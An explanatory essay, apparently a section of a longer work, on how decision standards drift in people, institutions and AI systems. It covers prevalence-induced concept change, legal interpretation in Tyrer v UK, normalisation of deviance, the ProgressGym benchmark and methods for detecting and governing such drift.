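Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback can explain the difference. In their first experiment, 51 people judged online whether dots were blue, in two runs of 600 dots. In one run, they were told after each answer whether it was right. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% in both runs. People then called more dots blue without feedback, as in the earlier experiments, but fewer with it. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who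 had the feedback run first did not expand the category in the run without it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often, suspect they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and compensate by saying "blue" more often. Feedback draws their attention to errors instead. Suppose a judge gets 10% of each kind of dot wrong. If 50 of 100 dots are blue, the judge makes 5 misses and 5 false alarms. If only 10 are blue, the judge makes 1 miss and 9 false alarms, and trying to correct those errors will lead the judge to say "blue" less often.

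Most institutions get feedback that is late and incomplete. Because of selective labels, an ethics board may learn that an approved study harmed someone but never that a rejected one would have been harmless, which could push it towards rejecting more. Lyu and colleagues gave feedback on every answer, so their results don't show what partial feedback does, and an operator can't assume which way standards will shift. In one study they cite, fingerprint examiners showed the visual-search pattern with feedback and no shift without it.

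### Attempts to repeat the result

The no-feedback run successfully repeated the dot experiment, although Levari was one of the researchers. In March 2026 the psychologist Lukas Roeseler reported a failed replication on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that recruits researchers for replications. He said he had reproduced the original dot analysis from the published data, but a student he supervised could not get the effect with new online participants.

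In 2024 Clearer Thinking, which re-runs published psychology experiments, repeated a study in which women judged whether computer-generated bodies were overweight. The original study, with 419 participants, found that ambiguous bodies seemed heavier once thin ones became common. The re-run, with 201, found no significant effect. Clearer Thinking attributes this to the design, which rarely showed the bodies most likely to change category, and doesn't treat the result as strong evidence against the hypothesis. But the original study used the same design and estimated a coefficient of 3.85, while the re-run's 95% interval was −0.38 to 1.43. A small sample alone wouldn't explain such a large gap unless the effect varies a lot between people, which the statistical model didn't allow for.

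The effect may well vary between people. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that some people, particularly older adults, don't show it. Neither failed replication used the research proposals, so neither tested the ethics result, which still rests on students who read a sentence or two about each proposal and decided alone. A real board reads a full protocol and discusses it, which might weaken the effect.

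### Tests on AI systems

Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network with a memory for recent inputs (an LSTM) on numbers from two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. The network then favoured the common category, the opposite of the human effect. It identified 61% of the rare items and nearly all of the common ones. Because training had rewarded it for matching the correct labels, the result resembles what people do when they receive feedback.

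Language models also react to the cases around the one they are deciding. In the refund experiments described earlier, Yao and colleagues also showed models past cases with the decisions removed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved a borderline request 26 percentage points less often when it appeared next to cases that deserved approval than when it appeared next to cases that deserved denial. This looks like the human effect, since a doubtful request seems worse next to stronger ones. The drop was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have denied, so the model wasn't simply correcting its mistakes.

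Those past cases, however, were near-copies of the request. In a test that more closely resembled a changing case mix, DeepSeek first decided three clear-cut cases and then a borderline one. It approved the borderline request 9 percentage points less often after three cases that clearly merited approval than after three that clearly merited denial, but the 95% interval ran from −27 to +5, so the difference could be due to chance.

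Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, showed twelve language models a series of earlier yes-or-no verdicts before each test item, such as a piece of code to review. In 15% of the combinations tested, the model's majority verdict differed from the one it gave without any history. The average shift was about twice as large on items the model was unsure about, and five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item. That removes the influence of earlier cases, but it can't correct a shift the model has already learned from human decisions.

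### The same kidney patients, several times

Judges can also change their answers when the case mix stays the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, child dependents and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and participants could take up to five sessions over about two weeks. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

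Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients sometimes swapped left to right so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Keswani and colleagues define response stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated choice that match that person's most common answer. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from that answer, depending on the choice. This rate was lowest when nearly every feature favoured the same patient.

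Model stability measures whether the person's way of deciding has changed. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session's 60 answers, had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 new choices, and calculated a measure similar to the kappa used for pathologists:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of choices and chance would give 50%, the result is 0.6.

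Splitting the participants at the median of each measure gave four groups.

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with stable models and unstable answers seem to have applied much the same standard throughout, but noisily. It is harder to tell whether the standard moved for the 153 who were unstable on both measures, because a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will differ from one session to the next even if the person hasn't changed. Keswani and colleagues report that this group's total shift in the weight given to each feature rose strongly over the sessions. But that total adds up squared changes, so it can't fall, and it would rise even for someone who answered at random.

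Two other results are better evidence of real change. Agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, though only slightly (a correlation of −0.12). Prediction errors also grew with the number of choices since training. This rise was significant in three of four tests for the 153 people, and smaller for everyone else. Noise alone would make predictions poor from the start but wouldn't make them steadily worse. Overall, a neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 points higher for these 153 people than for the most stable group.

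Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from reflection, experience or new values, and arbitrary if it comes from things like fatigue or wandering attention. Researchers often can't tell the two apart from choices alone. Participants with stable answers relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. The researchers conclude that someone has to ask people for their reasons. The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, so doctors' answers might be more stable. Two weeks is also too short to show how a standard changes over years.

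### A stricter board with a falling rejection rate

Suppose an ethics board receives equal numbers of ethical, ambiguous and unethical proposals, and rejects 5%, 40% and 95% of them respectively. It rejects 47% overall. A year later, only 4% of proposals are unethical and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds. If the board's standard stayed the same, it would reject about 25% overall. If it instead rejects 55% of the ambiguous proposals, the overall rate is 33%. Because this is down from 47%, the board looks more lenient even though it has become stricter. A system retrained on the second year's records will also reject 55% of ambiguous proposals.

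Comparing rejection rates within each kind of proposal would reveal the change, as long as someone other than the board sorts the proposals. If the board's idea of "unethical" has expanded, it will now classify as unethical some proposals it once called ambiguous. Levari and colleagues avoided this problem by using ratings from outsiders.

An AI system can also change the mix of cases people judge. When a platform's filter removes obvious violations, human moderators see a milder queue. If they respond as the students did, they will remove more borderline posts, and the next version of the filter will learn from those removals and leave them an even milder queue. Successful appeals against removals might slow or reverse this.

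### Telling noise from a trend

An institution can check whether its reviewers' standards have shifted by hiding a small set of test cases among their ordinary cases and repeating it every few months. Most of the test cases should be borderline, since judgements of clear cases barely change. The institution should also change names and other incidental details so that reviewers don't remember their earlier answers.

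The share of decisions that change is not enough by itself to show whether the standard has moved. Suppose reviewers decide 200 test cases twice, six months apart, and 30 decisions change. If 15 go from approval to rejection and 15 go the other way, random inconsistency could explain the changes. If 24 become rejections and 6 become approvals, the rejection rate has risen by 9 points. The formula used for regraded slides gives a standard error of 2.7 points, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 tries.

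This comparison fails if the institution picks test cases because reviewers approved them the first time. Any decision that changed would then change to a rejection, so random variation in reviewers' decisions would look like a stricter standard.

Changes can also cancel out, for example if a board becomes stricter about deception and more lenient about privacy. The timing of disagreements helps here. Suppose a reviewer approves a certain case with probability p₁ in one period and p₂ in another, and each answer is independent. Two answers from different periods will then disagree more often than two from the same period, on average, by

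(p₁ − p₂)²

A fall from 70% to 50% adds only 4 percentage points of disagreement, so this test needs many cases. But the square of the change is positive whichever way the standard moved, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. The table shows invented disagreement rates for three causes.

| Cause | Same day | A week apart | Six months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | 10% | 10% | 10% |
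| Moods that vary from day to day | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| A gradual change of standard | 10% | 10% | 16% |

An operator needs to know whether judgements are varying at random or the standard is moving, because the remedies conflict. Training on more records helps with random inconsistency, but when the standard is moving, the training data should include fewer old records. As with the regraded biopsies, the same people should judge the test cases each time.

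Lyu and colleagues suggest that inserted cases with known answers could also be used to give reviewers immediate feedback, which might hold their threshold steady. They warn that this adds to the workload and that the effects of occasional feedback are unknown. Test cases meant to measure the threshold should come without feedback, because feedback could move it. These cases should also be few, because adding many would change the case mix.

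## Which changes a system should follow, and who decides

An institution can use hidden test cases to find out whether its reviewers have become stricter, but not whether they should be. Lawyers have long argued about a similar question. When judges start to read an old text differently, their decisions alone don't show whether they are keeping the law up to date or getting it wrong.

### Birching on the Isle of Man

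The best-known argument for letting a standard change comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978). In 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man, a self-governing dependency of the British Crown, sentenced 15-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assaulting another pupil. The European Convention on Human Rights bans "degrading" punishment but doesn't define the word.

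The Court held by six votes to one that the birching was degrading. It called the convention a "living instrument" that judges must interpret in light of present-day conditions, and said that the penal standards commonly accepted in other member states had influenced its decision. Most of those states did not use judicial corporal punishment.

But in 1977 the island's parliament voted 31 to 1 to keep the birch for violent crimes by young men, and a petition to keep it gathered 31,000 signatures in an electorate of about 45,000. The Court replied that islanders might think the birch an effective deterrent precisely because it was degrading.

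A system trained on the island's court sentences would have learned that birching was rare but acceptable, since police carried out 25 birchings between 1966 and 1977, while one trained on sentences from the rest of Europe would have learned that courts no longer ordered it. An operator who wants to follow present-day standards therefore has to choose whose practice to follow.

The Court usually looks for broad agreement. *The Living Instrument & Margin of Appreciation Principles*, a guide from the British Institute of Human Rights, explains that the Court needs a consensus across many countries before it develops the law in this way. Where countries differ, it leaves them some freedom, called the margin of appreciation. *Between Forbearance and Audacity*, a study of how the Court has treated torture and degrading treatment, finds that in its early decades the Court widened the ban only when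 the stakes were low and a consensus was emerging.

### Meaning fixed at adoption

Originalists, who are most influential in the United States, hold that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. Their main argument is that judges who update a treaty or law impose obligations that the states that signed it, or the legislators who passed it, never agreed to. If the text is out of date, they say, the people with the power to amend it should do so. Critics answer that amendments can be almost impossible to pass, and that drafters who chose a word as broad as "degrading" probably expected later judges to use their own judgement.

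Many originalists accept that a fixed meaning can apply to new facts, as when a rule about searching people's papers covers their phones. Training a model on the earliest decisions and then freezing it would therefore be a poor imitation of originalism. The model would learn how the first officials applied the text, including their mistakes.

The dissenting judge in Tyrer's case, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, raised a different objection, that people can think a punishment undesirable without thinking it degrading. He accepted that modern opinion had turned against corporal punishment, and admitted that his own schooldays, when beatings were routine, might have coloured his view. His distinction matters for anyone who learns from records. If courts stop ordering a punishment, sentencing records don't show whether judges came to see it as degrading, ineffective or too expensive, and only the first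 reason bears on what the convention bans.

European governments reopened the argument in 2025, over migration. *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration* (Gauci, 2026) describes a letter in which nine leaders complained that the Court had stretched the convention beyond its original intentions. In May 2026 all 46 member states adopted a compromise, the Chișinău Declaration, which is not legally binding. In the text, reproduced in EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation*, the states accept that the convention is a living instrument and that the Court interprets it with authority. But they also say that the level of severity at which treatment counts as inhuman or degrading must remain "high and constant".

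The Council of Europe presents the declaration as support for the Court and its independence. Gauci reports that most legal commentators see it as an attempt to influence the judges while relevant cases are pending. He adds that governments may now cite the declaration in court as evidence of current conditions, so the living-instrument approach could also lead judges to narrow a right.

A system that advises officials on the convention should keep applying the existing case law until the Court changes it. The system could warn them that a change is possible, but it should not treat the governments' declaration as an amendment, because the governments chose not to amend the treaty.

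### What a prediction can offer a judge

A judge in a hard case makes a rule that later courts will apply. The rule has to fit the earlier cases, but several rules may do so, and a machine learning model trained to find what those cases have in common may not find the one the judge has good reason to choose. In Tyrer's case, there was almost no precedent to learn from. Three months earlier, the Court had decided a major case about ill-treatment but deliberately left the meaning of "degrading punishment" undecided.

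In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken argue that a prediction alone gives a judge no useful information about a particular case, though some people hope that predictions could still make judges more consistent. Suppose 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If all we know about a man is that he is called Giovanni, 80% is a sensible estimate of the chance that he is Italian, but not once we learn that his surname is Dutch. A judge who has read the file always knows more than the predicted outcome, so a model's 80% accuracy doesn't mean that 80% of judges would decide this case as it predicts.

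Requiring every judge to follow the same predictive model would make their rulings consistent. The model would then predict rulings with 100% accuracy, and lawyers would tend to treat its predictions as legally correct, even if the decisions it had learned from were wrong. Judges who only had to consult it might still feel pressure to agree with it and think less hard about the case.

Bex and Prakken allow an exception if a legal system mainly aims to make as few errors as possible in the long run, as a bank aims to limit its losses on loans, and research shows that judges err less when they follow the model. They then see no reason in principle against relying on it. But they think most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case, as a borrower wants the bank to consider personal circumstances. They see more promise in systems that give explanations. If a system identified legally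 relevant reasons, it could help a judge whatever its accuracy, because the judge could check them. Before courts used such a system, experts would need to rate its explanations, and trials would need to test whether judges decided better with them.

### Normalisation of deviance

Following every change in practice can be dangerous even when everyone acts in good faith. In her 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Early in the shuttle programme, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, the earlier decisions made it easier to accept that too.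 On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed and seven people died. Vaughan found that managers and engineers had mostly followed NASA's procedures.

Such a change is hard to see because each round differs little from the one before. Suppose reviewers accept damage up to 10% worse than the worst that has so far come back safely. After ten rounds, they accept 2.6 times the original damage. A drift detector that compares each year with the last might never raise an alarm, and a model retrained every year would learn the latest limit. Comparing each decision with the original design would reveal the problem in the first round.

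The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If a certain level of damage destroys one flight in 50, ten flights in a row will still return safely 82% of the time.

Unlike at St George's, the practice itself moved here, and unlike in the ethics experiments, people examined each step and approved it.

### ProgressGym: learning from nine centuries of change

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on human values, have begun to treat changes in those values as a distinct problem. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, list change over time among the field's three core challenges. Most training methods use people's preferences from a single point in time, so a widely used system could prolong today's moral mistakes.

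Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for methods meant to avoid this. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two versions of the language model Llama 3 on that century's text, to stand in for people of the time. They then used 5,104 questions to represent each model's values as 19 numbers, and compared these to measure how similar two models' values are.

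The tests move forward a century at a time. In Follow, a method is given the current century's preferences and has to match that century's values. In Predict, it is given the same preferences but scores higher for matching the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the simulated people are also retrained partly on the AI system's answers, and the score depends on how close those people come to the values of later centuries.

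Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of method. "Lifelong" methods retrain the system on each new century's preferences. "Extrapolative" methods project those preferences forward and train the system on the projection. Suppose support for some practice was 20%, 30% and 45% in three successive centuries. A straight line through the last two figures gives 60% one century later, and a curve through all three gives 90% two centuries later.

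Each method used one of two standard training techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on choices between pairs of answers. Where the researchers tried two variants, the table gives the better result. Higher scores are better, but scores from different tests can't be compared.

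| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| Extrapolative, straight line | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | Failed | 36.5 |
| Extrapolative, curve | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | Failed | 39.0 |

Extrapolation helped with RLHF on the first two tests, but in Coevolve it damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. A lifelong method that made no forecast scored best on Predict, the test designed to reward foresight. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also found that their historical models reflect the values of their centuries only to a limited extent, and they note that the texts have little cultural diversity. The comparison doesn't include a system that never changed, so we can't tell how much even the lifelong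 methods gained from following changes in values.

A more basic objection is that extrapolating a trend assumes the trend is progress. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, and they don't choose which values are better, but their scores for Predict and Coevolve give more weight to later centuries. If the last century in the data had brought back slavery, a system that shared that century's values would have scored highest.

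Trends over a few decades are an even worse guide. Someone who extrapolated the trend in Southern US voting law from 1870 to 1900 would have predicted that even fewer Black citizens would be able to vote in the future, but the trend later reversed. Such reversals may average out over nine centuries, but an institution deciding whether to retrain its system has perhaps five or ten years of records.

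Forecasts can still be useful for planning. A lender that expects a rule to loosen next year can prepare for more applications. But applying the new rule now would be wrong, because nobody has adopted it.

Some changes are meant to be temporary. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that AI systems should reason about values over long periods, partly because people make short-term compromises. In their example, an employee who values honesty withholds information from a client during a negotiation because a manager asks them to. A system that learned from the negotiation alone might conclude that the employee no longer cared about honesty.

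### A model of lock-in

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the opposite danger, a system that holds people back. The three Google DeepMind researchers model people who each have a personal AI assistant. V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. At each step,

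new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant updates its picture at learning rate λ. The person learns from experience at rate w, but the assistant pulls the person back towards its picture with strength α. The full model adds the influence of friends and random variation. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", which they acknowledge is an unusual use of the term.

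If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person ends up behind them by

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

The first factor is how far the person would lag without an assistant, and the second is how much the assistant adds. The table gives the lag, and the time needed to close half the gap after a sudden change, for w = 0.05. It leaves out friends and random variation.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Steps behind a steady change | Steps to close half of a sudden gap |
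|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

A strong pull does most harm when the assistant learns slowly. In the researchers' simulations, recovery from a sudden change slowed sharply once the pull (α) was above 0.25 and the learning rate (λ) was below 0.1. People also kept using the outdated assistant, because in the model their trust depends on whether the assistant agrees with them, not on whether either is right.

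Tomašev and colleagues describe some of these people as trapped, but in the equations above the gap eventually closes as long as λ and w are both above zero. If the assistant never updates, the person does get stuck. With α = 0.5, they would stop only an eleventh of the way towards the new conditions.

Conditions themselves may depend on people's values, as when a legislature responds to public opinion. If E moves towards the population's average values at rate κ, its speed falls to

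v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

When κ equals w, society changes at half the outside speed without assistants, and at one-seventh of that speed with the assistants in the table's third row. The researchers call this double stagnation.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest reducing the assistant's pull, and making it learn faster, whenever a person's values fall behind conditions. This works in simulation, where the program has the value of E. In reality nobody can measure E directly, so somebody would have to decide what counts as falling behind. The model also assumes that moving towards E is good. They admit that it can't distinguish a useful change from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a strong pull towards the past might then protect people. In Vaughan's case, an adviser that kept applying the original design limit would have been right.

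### Why some cases need an independent decision

The first equation also describes an institution that retrains a system on its own records. Suppose the invented lender decides to approve 68% of strong applications instead of 80%, but a system makes 90% of the decisions by copying the record. Staff decide the other 10%, chosen at random, by the new standard. After one round, the record for strong applications shows an approval rate of

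0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 68% = 78.8%

The system learns this rate and applies it in the next round. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so 0.9ⁿ of the original gap remains after n rounds. After ten rounds, about 35% of the gap remains, and the system still approves about 72% of strong applications.

| Share of cases people decide | Gap left after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
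|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

If the system makes every decision, the gap never closes. There is also no sign of it, because the system's decisions perfectly match a record that the system itself produced. Bex and Prakken describe this lock-in, and St George's risked it once its program did all the initial screening.

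If the lender records who made each decision and trains only on those made by people, the gap closes in one round, apart from sampling error. With 100 human decisions on strong applications, the estimated approval rate would be accurate to within about 9 percentage points, and with 1,000 to within about 3. Accuracy then depends on the number of human decisions rather than their share of the total. An institution with a million cases a year might need people to decide only a few thousand of them, though it would need more to learn how the standard treats unusual cases.

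This works only if staff make their decisions independently. If they see the system's recommendation first and simply accept it half the time, only 5% of all decisions are independent, and in the mixed record 60% of the gap remains after ten rounds. The cases must also be a random sample. Many institutions send people only the cases that are difficult for a system, which would leave no evidence that the standard for easy cases had changed. A random sample also shows reviewers an ordinary mix of cases, which makes a shift like the one in the ethics experiments less likely.

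Reserving cases for staff is unfair to some applicants. While staff and the system apply different standards, a strong applicant has a 68% chance of approval from staff and a higher chance from the system. The lender could avoid this by using staff decisions on the sample only to update the system, which would then change for everyone at once. But it would have to pay for decisions that settle no one's application, and staff may take less care when their decisions have no consequences, as pupils seem to have done with England's reference test.

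### Testing whether a change is legitimate

Independent decisions show what standard people apply now, but not whether a system should adopt it. An institution could ask whether someone with the authority to change the standard did so, whether the change was public, whether anyone gave reasons for it, and whether the change survived review. The table applies these tests to changes described in this and earlier sections.

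| Change | Authority | Publicity | Reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court rules that birching is degrading | Yes, though originalists would object | Yes | Yes | Member states still accept the approach |
| US Supreme Court's new patent test in *Alice* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still in force |
| Meta's unpublished exception for sports | Yes | Not at first | None published | Oversight Board split over the old rules |
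| Shuttle engineers accept more seal damage | Yes | Mostly internal | Yes | Passed repeatedly before the accident |
| Students reject more ambiguous research proposals | No | No | No | None |

Authority is the most useful test to apply first, because it identifies whom the operator should ask. The students changed their threshold without deciding to, so a system should not copy them unless the board they stood in for would knowingly adopt the stricter standard. An institution's authority also has limits. St George's could choose its own admissions criteria but had to comply with Acts of Parliament, and the Isle of Man's parliament could not override the convention, however popular the birch was.

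Publishing a change lets the people it affects follow the new standard or object to it. Meta did not publish its sports exception, so anyone who held back a post that the exception allowed was obeying a rule Meta no longer enforced. Some standards have to stay partly secret, such as the signs a bank uses to detect fraud, but the bank can still tell a regulator about a change.

When an institution gives reasons for a change, others can check whether the change fits the rule it is meant to apply. Fitzmaurice could challenge the majority on the difference between "undesirable" and "degrading" because the judges had explained their reasoning and not just listed sentences.

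The shuttle decisions show that a change can pass most of these tests and still end in disaster. Officials with authority gave reasons, and reviewers approved them. Review does little good if the reviewers start from the last decision and share the assumptions of the people they are checking. It should include someone from outside the group who compares the new standard with the original, not just the previous one.

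Review is also slow. The Court ruled on Tyrer's birching six years after it happened, and most decisions are never appealed. An operator who waited for a review to uphold each change would apply many outdated standards. A reasonable default is to follow a change once a person or body with the authority to make it has adopted it openly and given reasons, and to undo it if a later review rejects it. Until the change is adopted, the system should keep the old standard, unless that standard breaks a law that binds the institution. The operator should also keep a list of the cases that would be decided differently under the new standard, so that the institution can reopen them if it adopts the change.
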